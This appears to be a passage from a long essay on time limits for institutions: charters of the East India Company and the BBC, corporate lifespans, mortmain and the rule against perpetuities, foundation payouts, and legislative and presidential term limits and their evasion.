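- In 1833 Parliament ended the remaining monopoly and told the company to close its commercial business. It continued to govern India on behalf of the Crown.
- In 1853 Parliament let it go on governing with no new end date, but took away the directors' control over appointments to the Indian civil service.

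The deadlines let the company's opponents plan when to campaign. Merchants and manufacturers in cities such as Liverpool and Glasgow petitioned hard before the 1813 renewal. Under Olson's theory, such opponents should be effective, since each stood to gain a lot from access to the trade. The Indians who paid the company's taxes had no vote at any renewal.

Charter renewals played a smaller part in ending the East India Company's role in government. Parliament put its rule under supervision in 1773 and 1784, after financial trouble and scandal, without waiting for the charter to run out. The Crown took over completely in 1858, after the Indian rebellion of 1857, when the company's charter no longer had an expiry date.

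Winding up the company took another 16 years. The Crown inherited its army, and about 10,000 of the European soldiers took their discharge when the government refused them a new enlistment payment. Under the 1833 settlement, Indian taxes funded a dividend to shareholders of 10.5% a year, or £630,000 on £6 million of stock. The government bought the shareholders out in 1874 at twice the face value of their shares. Parliament dismantled the company without a serious fight with its shareholders, largely because it used other people's money to pay them generously.

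### Why most companies no longer expire

In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures created most corporations by individual acts and often limited their lives to 20 to 50 years. Some states wrote a limit into their constitutions. Delaware's 1831 constitution capped most new charters at 20 years unless the legislature re-enacted them. Michigan's 1850 constitution set a 30-year limit for most corporations but exempted railways, plank roads and canals, which needed more time to pay for themselves.

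Granting charters individually also invited corruption, because legislators could give these valuable favours to friends or withhold them from friends' competitors. General incorporation laws removed that power by letting anyone who met standard conditions form a company by filing papers. New York passed an early one for manufacturers in 1811, which limited a company's life to 20 years and its capital to $100,000. A broader New York law in 1848 let companies last up to 50 years. Late in the century New Jersey, and then Delaware, competed for incorporation fees by offering looser terms, including unlimited life.

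General incorporation also left little reason to limit a company's life. If anyone can form a company by filing a form, its owners can replace it when it expires, so a time limit mostly affects owners who forget to renew. There would also be too many renewals to review properly. Delaware now has about two million registered companies and other business entities. If each had a 20-year term, the state would have to consider 100,000 renewals a year, or about 400 every working day.

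Delaware corporations now exist perpetually by default, though founders can choose a fixed term. States still cancel companies that stop paying fees or filing reports, but this removes abandoned companies rather than powerful ones. A court can dissolve a company for serious abuse, but only if somebody brings a case. Founders gained equal access to incorporation, but the public no longer has a regular occasion to consider whether a particular corporation should continue. That seems a good trade for ordinary businesses. The case for an expiring charter is stronger when a corporation has public money or privileges that its rivals cannot get simply by incorporating.

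### The BBC's charter

The British Broadcasting Corporation has operated under a series of royal charters since 1927. Most of its income comes from a licence fee, which households must pay if they watch live television or use its iPlayer service. The current charter runs until the end of 31 December 2027, subject to a separate article on dissolution and winding up. Ministers negotiate a new charter and Parliament debates the draft, but the King grants it on ministers' advice, without an Act of Parliament.

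BBC charters have usually lasted about ten years. The current one runs for 11 years, with a mid-point review. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the government chose that term in 2016 to keep renewal clear of elections. That reasoning relied on Parliament sitting for fixed five-year terms, but there was an early election in 2017, and Parliament repealed the fixed terms in 2022.

*Britain's Story* (2025), the UK government's consultation paper on the BBC's next charter, sets out arguments for and against expiry. Regular renewal lets the government, Parliament and the public hold the BBC to account and update its duties as the media change. But it also creates uncertainty and may give politicians a chance to interfere. The paper acknowledges that the BBC would cease to exist at midnight on the charter's final day if no new one replaced it.

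In March 2026 the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, announced that the BBC would get a permanent charter, ending what she called a "bizarre situation", as Eastern Eye's *Lisa Nandy ends BBC's fight for survival with permanent royal charter* (2026) reports. She told MPs in July that governments would still renegotiate the BBC's remit, structure and funding every decade. Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, suggested that in practical terms nothing would change. Nandy agreed, except that a renewal would no longer put the BBC's survival in doubt. Hinds replied that the BBC could not exist without funding, according to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

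The Media Reform Coalition's *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* (2026) makes a similar criticism from the opposite direction. The coalition, which wants the public to have a direct say in running the BBC, argues that ministers influence it through the terms of the charter, board appointments and the licence fee. Removing the expiry date would leave all three in place, and a hostile government could still pass a law to override a permanent charter. The coalition also complains, correctly, that the consultation paper (the Green Paper) never proposed a permanent charter, but the government did discuss the idea there and promised to look at ways of giving the BBC more certainty.

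Hinds and the coalition are right that the expiry date is not the main source of government influence. No recent government has seriously threatened to let the BBC disappear, and when a charter was due to end in 1976, ministers extended it twice, to 1981. Loss of funding is a more realistic threat. The BBC's licence fee income has fallen by more than 30% in real terms over the past decade, even though charters guaranteed the BBC's existence throughout. The government also appoints the chair and four other members of the board. Nandy told MPs that she wanted to give up the four appointments but keep appointing the chair, which might do more for editorial independence than a permanent charter.

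Supporters of a permanent BBC charter often cite the Bank of England, which has one. But as the UK government points out, detailed Acts of Parliament accompany the Bank's charter, so ministers need Parliament's agreement to rewrite its main duties. The government has rejected putting the BBC on a statutory footing. A permanent charter would therefore protect the BBC's existence much better than it would protect the charter's terms.

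Regular renewal also lets the government add duties without paying for them. In September 2026 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in *Time for a "bold, confident and unapologetic" approach* (2026) that any new responsibilities must come with enough money or an acceptance that the BBC will do less elsewhere. In October the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee called the charter review a fork in the road and said in *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) that without change the BBC faced managed decline.

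At the start of December 2026, the government had not yet published the firm proposals it had promised by the end of the year. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that ministers had not decided how to reform the licence fee, as Hibbs (2026) reports in *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*. A draft charter and a parliamentary debate come next, and the new charter is due to take effect on 1 January 2028.

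How much a permanent charter protects the BBC will depend on what happens if the BBC and a future government cannot agree on new terms. If the old terms and funding continue until there is an agreement, the BBC can refuse a bad offer and wait. If the funding lapses on a set date, the government keeps nearly all the bargaining power it has now, and the BBC could be left with a permanent charter and no money. Nandy did not tell the committee which of these would happen.

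## Limiting how long property can be tied to one purpose

An institution that lives on its own property can last for centuries without support from voters, customers or new donors, whereas even a BBC with a permanent charter would need ministers to agree to its funding. Such an institution is hardest to change when nobody may sell its property or use it for another purpose, because those limits bind even its managers. In 1805 Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, refused to let Leeds Grammar School spend its sixteenth-century endowment on teaching French and German, because the founder had provided for a grammar school, which meant one that taught Greek and Latin.

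A legal power ends when the law behind it expires, but land and money remain, so a time limit on property must also settle who gets it next. This can help with enforcement, since the next owner has a reason to claim the property. But the current owner can also try to evade the limit by putting the property in a friend's name or moving it under another state's law. An AI-run organisation with assets could do the same, although an agency could not do this with its powers.

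### Land in the dead hand

In medieval England most landholders held their land from a lord, who held it from a higher lord, and so on up to the king. When a tenant died, the lord collected a payment from the heir, controlled the land if the heir was a child, and took it back if there was no heir. A monastery never died, so a lord whose tenant gave land to one lost these sources of income for good. People called such ownership mortmain, from the French for "dead hand". *Mortmain in Medieval Boroughs* describes a similar complaint in towns, where clergy often resisted paying their share of local taxes.

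Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279* gives the text of Edward I's ban. Nobody, religious or not, could buy, sell or receive land in any way that brought it into mortmain. If somebody did, the immediate lord had a year to seize the land. If he didn't, the next lord up had six months, and eventually the king could take it. The drafting was clever because it left enforcement to people who stood to gain land, with a backup if one of them was lazy or complicit.

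The statute *Quia Emptores* of 1290 let free landholders sell their land as they pleased, with the buyer taking the seller's place under the same lord. It also barred anyone from using these sales, by "policy" or "craft", to put land into mortmain. According to New Zealand Legislation's *Quia Emptores 1289*, the statute remained part of New Zealand law until 2008.

Religious houses had good lawyers. *Mortmain*, an early *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article, lists their methods and Parliament's responses:

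- They took leases of a thousand years or more instead of buying. The 1279 statute covered leases.
- They sued a landholder over an invented claim, and by agreement he put up no defence, so the court awarded them the land. From 1285 a jury had to check whether the claim was real.
- They had other people hold land for them and pass on the income. Parliament closed this route in 1391, more than a century after the first ban. The statute, which Ames Foundation's *The Age of Equity* reprints, told these holders to get a royal licence or sell.
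- They bought fields next to churches and consecrated them as churchyards. The 1391 statute dealt with that too.

Each new rule prohibited the latest trick, and lawyers moved on to another. Some of the tricks remained in use after the monasteries closed. The friendly lawsuit became a standard way to transfer land, and the practice of holding land for someone else's benefit developed into the modern trust.

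A monastery could also ask the king for a licence. Jones (1975), in *The Crown, Three Benedictine Houses, and the Statute of Mortmain, 1279–1348*, found that Thorney Abbey got a licence in 1314 to acquire land worth £20 a year and took until 1392 to use it up. The abbey also evaded the statute in scores of transactions, which accounted for a sizeable minority of the land it acquired between 1279 and 1348. From 1312 the Crown let religious houses count illegal acquisitions against their licences.

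Licences increasingly became a source of royal revenue, much as renewals of the Bank of England's privileges did later, and the ban came to work more like a permit system with a fee. It may still have slowed the Church's acquisition of property, but donors' tastes were changing and the economy was getting worse, so it is hard to say how much of any slowdown the law caused.

### The rule against perpetuities

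Families also wanted to tie up land. From 1285 a landowner could entail an estate, so that it passed from one generation to the next and no holder could sell it. By 1472 the courts were letting holders break an entail with the kind of friendly lawsuit that monasteries had used. Lawyers responded by writing gifts that depended on future events, and judges had to decide how far in the future those events could be.

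In the Duke of Norfolk's Case (1682), an earl had arranged for an estate to pass to his younger son Charles if an older son, Henry, inherited the title. Lord Nottingham, the Lord Chancellor, said that perpetuities "fight against God" by pretending to a stability that human affairs do not have. But he upheld this gift because Henry would inherit the title within the lifetime of people already living or not at all. He would not name a general limit, and said only that he would stop wherever a "visible Inconvenience" appeared. The courts did not settle on an exact period until the 1830s.

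Under the rule they arrived at, an interest in property is valid only if it is certain, when it is created, to vest or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive at that time. Lawyers call that person a "life in being". Roughly, an interest vests once we know who holds it and no condition remains except the end of any earlier interest.

Suppose Ruth dies and leaves a house in trust for her son Daniel for life, and then for those of his children who reach 21. The gift to the children is valid because Daniel is alive when Ruth dies, and every child's interest must vest or fail within 21 years of his death. By then, each child will have either turned 21 or died. The law allows a few extra months for a child born after Daniel dies.

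If the age were 25 instead, the traditional rule would make the gift to Daniel's children void from the start, even if all his existing children were over 25 and he planned no more. Daniel could have another child after Ruth's death and die when that child is one. The child would not turn 25 for another 24 years, by which time everyone alive when Ruth died might have been dead for more than 21 years. Many states have softened the rule, for instance by waiting to see what actually happens.

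The rule against perpetuities limits uncertainty about who will own the property, not the length of a trust. The Ames Foundation gives the example of land that goes to A for life, then to A's children for their lives, then to B. B's interest is valid because it vests immediately, even though B's family may wait a century for the land. If the gift to B instead takes effect one day after the last child's death, it is void. In practice, the rule limited most family trusts to roughly 100 years, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. That lets a donor provide for people she knows and for their children while they grow up, so it seems a more natural limit than Jefferson's 19 years.

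### How states competed to drop the rule

In 1986 Congress gave wealthy families a reason to want longer trusts by taxing transfers that skip a generation but exempting a fixed amount per donor. Property in an exempt trust stays free of the tax for as long as the trust lasts, so the saving depends on how long state law allows the trust to last. The exemption for a married couple was nearly $26 million in 2023 and is now $30 million.

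At the current estate tax rate of 40%, a fortune taxed at three successive deaths shrinks to 0.6^3, or about 22%, of what it would otherwise have been. A dynasty trust, which benefits one generation after another without being taxed at each death, could therefore leave the family with more than four times as much. The actual advantage is smaller because heirs who inherited outright would have their own exemptions.

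Lawyers and bankers lobbied state legislatures to repeal the rule against perpetuities or extend its time limit. *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan, 2023) reports that nearly two-thirds of American jurisdictions had weakened or repealed the rule by the end of the twentieth century. Donors can choose the law of a state where they do not live. South Dakota had more than $367 billion in trust assets by the end of 2020. *Who Killed the Rule Against Perpetuities?* (McCouch) cites studies that link repeal, combined with favourable state income tax, to larger trust holdings.

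The number of states that allow dynasty trusts depends on how long a trust must be able to last to count as one. The Nation's *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and Wealth Tax-Free* reports that 28 states let trusts last indefinitely or nearly so. Gislason's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*, from a law firm, says that over 30 other states already allowed trusts to last more than 90 years when Minnesota adopted a 500-year limit in August 2025. Around 30 is a reasonable figure for the end of 2026. Florida allows 1,000 years. Greenleaf Trust's *The 'Modern' Trust* (2026) describes states updating their laws almost every year to move up an annual ranking for trust business.

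Some state constitutions ban perpetuities. Bundy and Bundy (2026) point out in *Private Wealth 2026* that Arkansas's constitution calls them "contrary to the genius of a republic". Horowitz and Sitkoff argue in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* that a perpetual trust is effectively an entail, and that states with such a ban are therefore not allowed to recognise one. Nevada and Tennessee have similar constitutional bans, but their legislatures allow trusts of 365 and 360 years. Somebody has to bring a case to enforce the ban, but the donor, the trustee and the living beneficiaries usually all prefer the trust to continue.

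Defenders can fairly say that long trusts do not freeze property as entails did. A trustee can normally sell a farm and buy shares, and the states at the top of the ranking make it easy to rewrite a trust's terms with little court involvement. This flexibility answers much of the complaint about wasted land but does little about inherited wealth, since a trust that can adapt to changes in tax and family circumstances is likely to last longer. Cronan proposes making it easier for courts to end or modify old trusts, as judges once did with entails. That could work, but a state that tried it alone would probably lose trust business to other states.

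### The case against perpetual endowments

The rule against perpetuities never set a maximum life for charities, so a donor could endow a hospital forever, even though the same donor could not tie up a house for great-great-grandchildren.

The French economist Turgot attacked this privilege in 1757, in an article for the *Encyclopédie*. According to *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs*, he judged foundations solely by their public utility and thought that they locked up capital that could have been invested productively and encouraged idleness among the people they supported. Turgot also doubted that founders could pass their zeal on to the staff of later centuries. If everyone who had ever lived had kept a tomb, he wrote, people would have to knock tombs down to find land to farm.

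John Stuart Mill accepted that a founder should control a gift for as long as he could reasonably foresee its effects. Mill argued in 1833 that the state should then be free to put the money to a better public use, provided it looked after those already living on it. But he also valued endowments because they could support ideas and kinds of teaching that the majority did not yet want. The Spectator's *Mr Mill on Endowments* described his 1869 essay on the subject as moderate enough to help the case for a bill to reform endowed schools.

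People have sometimes opposed endowments for reasons other than their permanence. *Perpetual Foundations* (2020) notes that hostility to endowments was a long-standing anti-Catholic theme by Mill's day. A government that can redirect any old endowment can also use that power against institutions it dislikes, which is a good reason to let a court decide.

Courts in England and America have long had the power to redirect a gift to a similar purpose if the original one becomes impossible or impracticable. This power is known as *cy-près*, from the French for "as near as possible". Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. In 1867, after the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery, a Massachusetts court approved using the money to help people who had been enslaved.

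Judges have been much less willing to redirect a gift that is merely a poor use of money. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth about $10 million for the benefit of Marin County, one of the richest counties in California, and they soon grew to more than $250 million. The foundation in charge wanted to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, but in 1986 a court refused because it was still possible to spend it in Marin. Mill would presumably have asked whether the money could do more good elsewhere, and it obviously could.

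### Why a 5% payout does not end a foundation

In 1969 Congress required American private foundations to pay out a minimum amount each year. The minimum is now about 5% of the value of their investments, and reasonable administrative costs count towards it. Also in 1969, the Senate Finance Committee approved a 40-year limit on foundations' tax exemption, but the full Senate removed it.

Paying out a fixed percentage of a fund's remaining assets each year can shrink the fund but never exhaust it. Suppose a foundation with $100 million earns 7% a year while prices rise by 2%. After one year it has $107 million, pays out 5% of that and keeps $101.65 million, which is worth $99.66 million in the previous year's money. At that rate the fund would take about 200 years to lose half its real value. Even if it paid out 10% a year, it would still have nearly a third of its starting real value after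 20 years.

A foundation that wants to close after 20 years can instead pay out a level amount each year. If *r* is the real return and *n* the number of years, the annual payment as a share of the starting sum is *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). With a 5% real return over 20 years, this comes to 8.02%, or about $8 million a year in today's money from a fund of $100 million. A perpetual foundation would pay about $5 million a year, so it would take a little over 30 years to give away the same total, but its payments would continue after that.

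A foundation does more good by spending its money early than by lasting indefinitely if the problem gets harder or more expensive to solve faster than its investments grow. Money for an epidemic does far more good at the start, whereas a museum needs money for upkeep every decade. The payout rule doesn't make trustees consider this difference. Philanthropy Daily complains that perpetual foundations usually spend as little as the rule allows.

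### Foundations that chose to close

Many people who favour a closing date want to protect the donor's wishes rather than free the money from them. Heather Higgins argues in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* that legal means of enforcing those wishes mostly fail, and that only a limited life reliably stops later staff and trustees from drifting away from them. Her remedy would also satisfy Turgot, though he cared far less about what founders wanted.

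Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, told his fund in 1928 to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948. It is best known for helping build about 5,000 schools for black children in the segregated South, but most of them were built before he set the deadline, and the building programme ended in 1932. The fund shows that a foundation can close by a set deadline, but the schools are poor evidence that a deadline leads to better grants.

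The duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney founded Atlantic Philanthropies, which gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend about $200 billion over 20 years and close at the end of 2045. That averages $10 billion a year, whereas 5% of its endowment at the time (about $77 billion) would have been less than $4 billion. Much of the difference will come from money that Gates has yet to give.

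Thelin and Trollinger's *Forever is a Long Time* uses the examples of earlier donors who set time limits to challenge the assumption that universities must keep endowments forever. These cases show that closing a foundation is practical, but they cannot show that it makes the foundation more effective, because donors who choose closure are often unusually involved in their own giving and might have given just as effectively without a time limit.

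If a closing foundation's last grants go into university endowments, the money stays as tied up as before, under different trustees. Donors who object to perpetual funds should therefore also require recipients to spend the money by a set date.

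## Limiting how long people hold office

When a foundation closes on a set date, its trustees lose their power over it. In most other institutions, the people in charge can stay for as long as they keep winning elections or reappointment, and holding office helps them do that. They become well known, give jobs and contracts to people who then owe them favours, and choose many of the officials who are supposed to oversee them. A term limit takes these advantages away from the individual officeholder.

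Term limits replace the officeholder but leave the office's powers, the party and the staff in place. Mexican presidents served a single six-year term, yet their party, the PRI, governed for over 70 years. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, count 11 PRI presidents between 1938 and 2000. The ban on re-election may have helped the party last, because ambitious politicians who stayed loyal could expect a turn at a good job.

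### Rotation in Athens and Rome

Classical Athens filled most of its offices by lot, and a citizen could usually hold each one only once. The Council of 500, which prepared business for the citizens' assembly, consisted of men over 30 chosen by lot for one year, who could serve at most twice in their lives. Even if everyone served twice, the council needed 250 new members a year, so a large share of citizens sat on it at some point.

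The Athenians made an exception for generals because they thought experience mattered most in that job. They elected ten a year with no limit on re-election, and Pericles reportedly won 15 years in a row. They also worried about clerks, and a speech by Lysias from about 399 BC cites a law that barred anyone from serving the same board of officials twice as under-secretary. The officials were amateurs who served for a year at a time, so a clerk who stayed on would soon have known more than they did.

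Rome had two consuls, who served for a year. By the early second century BC, the rules set minimum ages for the main offices and required a ten-year gap before anyone could hold the same office again. Around 151 BC Rome banned second consulships altogether. But the Romans made exceptions when they were frightened. After Germanic tribes destroyed a Roman army in 105 BC, voters made the general Gaius Marius consul for five years running. Sulla, who had seized power by force, restored the ten-year gap in about 81 BC. Pompey was nonetheless consul in 55 BC and 52 BC, and by 44 BC Julius Caesar was dictator for life.

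Rome limited how long a man could hold office, but not how long he could command an army. From 326 BC it could extend a commander's authority after his year as consul ended, and long wars far from Italy made extensions common. Caesar spent most of the 50s BC in Gaul with soldiers who depended on him for pay, loot and land. When the Senate told him to give up his command in 49 BC, he invaded Italy. Athenian rotation lasted most of two centuries, interrupted by two short-lived coups, probably because each council member commanded no army and shared the office with 499 others.

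### Choosing the terms

Drafters of a term limit must decide whether to ban only consecutive terms or any return to the office. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, favour a ban on consecutive terms, because a president who might return has less reason to overturn the rules, and rivals can gain strength while he is out of office. On this view, the American rule, which permanently bars a president after two elected terms, may not be the best model.

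The risk is that the president governs through a stand-in. Vladimir Putin did this from 2008 to 2012, as prime minister while Dmitry Medvedev was president. But stand-ins often pursue their own plans. In Versteeg and colleagues' data, four of the six leaders who relied mainly on this method failed. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa backed his former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, in the 2017 election. Within a year Moreno had held a referendum that blocked Correa's return.

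Longer limits preserve experience but give incumbents more time to entrench themselves. Suppose a legislature allows three two-year terms and every member serves all of them. A third of the members will always be new, and another third will be in their last term and unable to seek re-election. If the legislature allows six terms, each share falls to a sixth, but members have 12 years to build an advantage. California moved in this direction in 2012. It had allowed six years in the lower house and eight in the upper, and it now allows 12 in total, all of which a new member can serve in one house.

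Staggered terms prevent a whole body from changing at once. The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve have 14-year terms, with one term ending every two years, so a president who serves four years should fill only two seats. But governors often leave early, so presidents fill more.

A single long term suits officials who should not have to please whoever could reappoint them. The head of GAO, for example, serves one term of 15 years. Such a term also protects the official, because she is usually hard to remove before it ends.

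### What limits did to American legislatures

In the early 1990s, 21 US states adopted term limits for their legislators. Carey, Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 for *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, when the limits had begun to force members out in 11 states. They found that limits had virtually no effect on the backgrounds or ideology of the people who won seats, although many supporters had hoped to replace career politicians with a different kind of person.

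Members who served under term limits reported paying less attention to their own districts and more to other concerns. These self-reports are weak evidence, since most politicians want to be seen as putting the whole state first, but spending data are consistent with them. Aidt and Shvets (2011) studied seven states and found that legislators brought less state money to their districts when they could not run again. Because taxpayers across the state share the cost of a local project, this may benefit the public.

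*Time, Term Limits, and Turnover* (Moncrief, Niemi and Powell 2004) found that term limits halted a long decline in turnover in the 1990s. However, members also moved between chambers more often in states with limits, so one chamber gained some of the experience that the other lost.

Political scientists later measured legislators' effort directly, using more than 780,000 bills and 16 million individual votes from 14 states with term limits. They compared each member's last permitted term with the same person's earlier terms, after allowing for changes among colleagues over the same period. A simple comparison between members would have been misleading, because people who last long enough to reach a limit may be unusually able. In their final terms, members did less:

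- They missed about 12.7% of votes, compared with roughly 10% otherwise.
- They sponsored about 1.6 fewer bills, from an average of 27.
- Their committee work fell by about 8%, on an index that gives chairs more weight than ordinary members.

Their voting did not become systematically more extreme or more moderate. The overall drop in effort was larger in states that ban members for life than in those that let them return after a break. This is a drawback of lifetime bans to weigh against whatever they do to prevent entrenchment.

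These effects are modest. With a three-term limit, at most about a third of members are in their final term, so the share of votes missed across the chamber would rise by less than one percentage point. Party leaders also assign committee posts and may prefer members who need to impress voters. The researchers could not tell whether departing members were idle or helping constituents in less visible ways.

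The drop was even larger when the researchers compared departing members with equally senior legislators in New York and Texas, which have no term limits. This comparison addresses the objection that the colleagues used in the original one were less senior and still learning the job, which could exaggerate the drop.

### Where the power went

Opponents of legislative term limits predicted that inexperienced members would lose power to governors, staff and lobbyists. The evidence is strongest for governors. In the 2002 survey, Carey and colleagues found that governors and state agencies had gained influence over legislation, while majority party leaders and committee chairs had lost it. Leaders who must soon leave have less to offer members or threaten them with. In an earlier book, *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, Carey, Niemi and Powell found a similar shift from party leaders to governors,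 using a 1995 survey taken before the limits had removed anyone.

These surveys record legislators' views about power, and members might blame term limits for defeats that had other causes. But researchers who compared what legislatures did reached a similar conclusion. Legislatures with term limits were weaker in budget negotiations with the governor and produced fewer innovative policies.

If every legislator serves a full six years in two-year terms, members start each session with an average of two years' experience. They may then have to question an agency official who has worked on the same budget for 20 years. Governors often face term limits too, but most of the officials under them do not.

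The evidence that term limits shift power to the legislature's own staff is weaker. In their book, Carey, Niemi and Powell say only that power was "possibly" moving to them. In California, the 1990 measure that imposed term limits also cut the legislature's budget sharply, and many experienced staff left. These losses probably strengthened state agencies instead. This matters because legislators can dismiss their own researchers, whereas agency officials answer to the governor.

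A legislature could also rotate its staff, as Athens did with its under-secretaries, but it would lose more expertise. Good records and a non-partisan research office seem better, since they let new members check what officials tell them. Replacing AI models on a schedule raises a similar problem if each new model inherits records and tools that shape what it does.

The effect of term limits on lobbyists' influence is unclear. The Cato Institute, which supports term limits, cites evidence from Maine, Michigan and Ohio that they unsettled lobbyists by forcing them to build new relationships. Other research has found that interest groups have a lot of influence on legislation, especially on the work of term-limited members. Both could be true, because a new member owes lobbyists fewer favours but depends more on them for information.

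### Losing the reason to please voters

A politician who cannot run again has less to fear from voters. Brazilian mayors may serve only two consecutive terms. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used federal audits of towns chosen by lottery to compare mayors who could seek re-election with those who could not. Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less.

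The difference was larger in towns where people had less access to information. The prospect of re-election may therefore matter most where little else deters a mayor from stealing.

The comparison is difficult because second-term mayors have already won twice and may be better politicians. Ferraz and Finan therefore also compared mayors who had narrowly won a second term with first-term mayors who had narrowly won and later won again. These groups might still differ in other ways. Corruption is also hard to measure. When different research teams coded Brazilian audit reports by hand, the correlations between their estimates of the share of money affected ranged from only 0.48 to 0.71. The direction of the result is believable, but the 27% estimate is less precise than it looks.

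The study compares first and second terms, so it does not show that abolishing term limits would reduce corruption. A mayor in his fifth term might steal more than one in his first or second because he controls everyone who could catch him. A better response is to keep the limit and make up for the lost incentive, for example by auditing every mayor in the final term and publishing the results.

### How presidents evade term limits

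State legislators and mayors rarely control the people who enforce the limits on them, but presidents often do. Versteeg and colleagues studied 234 occasions in 106 countries, from 2000 to August 2018, when a president's last permitted term was due to expire. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of that term tried to stay in office, or about half if the strongest democracies are excluded. Most of the attempts came from leaders who had first gained power through democratic elections.

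None of the 60 attempts involved simply ignoring the constitution. Each leader, or his supporters, found a route that was at least arguably legal:

| Main route | Attempts | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Get courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a stand-in | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
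| Total | 60 | 40 |

If a third of the presidents who reached their term limit tried to evade it and two-thirds of those succeeded, about 22% of all who reached the limit evaded it. Most of the others left without seriously trying to stay. The success rate among those who tried makes term limits look weaker than they are, because it excludes leaders who wanted to stay but expected to fail.

All 16 attempts to abolish the limit succeeded, whereas 11 of the 15 attempts to add a single term failed. Leaders who already dominated their countries could abolish the limit, while weaker ones asked for as much as they thought they could get, so the pattern doesn't show that asking for more improves a president's chances.

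Popular resistance stopped 12 of the 15 amendments that failed. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had the support of his own party and of two former presidents who also wanted to run again. Protesters set fire to part of the Congress building, the Catholic Church opposed the plan, and Cartes dropped it. In Malawi, a proposal to abolish the limit fell three votes short in 2002. A later proposal for one extra term also failed, because religious groups, businesses and foreign donors had joined the opposition.

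The president's own party stopped two of the remaining amendments, in Zambia and Nigeria. A court stopped the other, in Colombia. Álvaro Uribe accepted its 2010 ruling against a third term even though some polls put his approval at 90%. In Niger, the constitutional court also ruled against the president, but he replaced the judges and stayed in office until the army overthrew him. Courts more often helped presidents stay, playing some part in 30% of the successful attempts.

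An amendment gives opponents a date and a clear grievance to organise around. Authoritarian leaders also tend to misjudge the risk, since people who are afraid to criticise a president will tell him or his pollsters that they support him.

These figures omit the best-known recent removal of a limit because Xi Jinping's second term as China's president did not end until 2023. In March 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the limit of two consecutive terms, and Xi began a third term five years later. The presidency is largely ceremonial. Xi's power comes mainly from leading the Communist Party and the military, posts that had no formal term limits. The change therefore removed a legal obstacle only to his remaining president, but it also signalled that he did not plan to give up the other two posts.

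### The attempts of 2025 and 2026

In at least 36 countries, the current head of state has changed the rules to stay in power or benefited from such a change, according to *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a report for the democracy group Freedom House (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026). Of those countries led by presidents, Freedom House rates more than 85% as "Not Free".

El Salvador's constitution banned consecutive presidential terms and did not allow that ban to be amended. Other amendments needed the approval of two successive legislatures, with an election in between. President Nayib Bukele's party used its majority to replace the judges of the constitutional court, which ruled in 2021 that he had a human right to run again (Reuters, *El Salvador scraps presidential term limits, opening door for another Bukele term*, 2025). The party later removed the requirement for a second legislature's approval.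 On 31 July 2025, the assembly abolished the term limit in three hours and 47 minutes (Olmedo, *From Term Limits to No Limits*, 2025).

Chad has repeatedly changed its rules on presidential term limits. Idriss Déby scrapped the limits in 2005, and a two-term limit returned in 2018 but allowed him two more terms. His son, Mahamat, removed the limit again in October 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The government did not have to hold a referendum because it called the changes "technical", according to International IDEA's *President Déby promulgates constitutional revisions entrenching his rule* (2025).

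Togo's leader instead moved to an office with no term limit. In 2024, the country's parliament adopted a new constitution that transferred executive power from the presidency to a new post, president of the Council of Ministers. Voters do not elect the holder of that post. Faure Gnassingbé, president since 2005, took it in 2025.

Zimbabwe's president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, was due to leave office in 2028, after his second five-year term. In July 2026 he signed an amendment that lengthens terms to seven years, so he can stay until 2030. ZimLive's *Mnangagwa signs law extending his rule to 2030, scrapping direct presidential vote* (2026) reports that the National Assembly approved the amendment by 226 votes to 41 and the Senate by 75 to 4. Legislators also extended their own terms and gave themselves the power to choose future presidents.

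A limit on the number of terms means little if the people in office can lengthen each term. Mnangagwa's supporters say the two-term limit still stands, according to CIVICUS's *Autocracy by legal means* (2026), and on paper it does. The human rights lawyer Doug Coltart also warned that a president might claim a new seven-year term each time parliament elected him.

### Who enforces the limit

Term limits on American state legislators mostly hold because other people can easily enforce them. Election officials, over whom the member has no power, keep the member's name off the ballot. But six of the 21 states that adopted limits in the early 1990s no longer had them a decade or so later. Courts struck down the limits in four of the six. In the other two, Idaho and Utah, the limits were ordinary statutes, and the legislators they restrained repealed them. A limit in a state constitution is safer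 because changing it normally takes a popular vote.

For more than a century, the two-term limit on American presidents was only a custom. George Washington declined to seek a third term in 1796, and his successors served no more than two until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940 and a fourth in 1944. The custom had some force with parties and voters, since Ulysses Grant and Theodore Roosevelt had both sought third terms earlier and failed, but it could not stop a president popular enough to win. The 22nd Amendment made the custom law in 1951 (Osborne, 2026, *Can a US president run for a third term?*).

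President Trump said in November 2026 that he would love to run again but the Constitution effectively prevented it, according to webindia123's *Id love to run again if I had chance* (2026). Changing the limit would normally take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. He controls neither, and state officials run the elections.

Courts can also enforce a limit if the president cannot replace the judges. In February 2024 Senegal's president, Macky Sall, tried to delay the election of his successor. The Constitutional Council blocked him, civil society groups protested, and the vote took place in March. This suggests that Versteeg and colleagues' finding about courts is slightly too pessimistic, though the judges in Senegal had a lot of public support.

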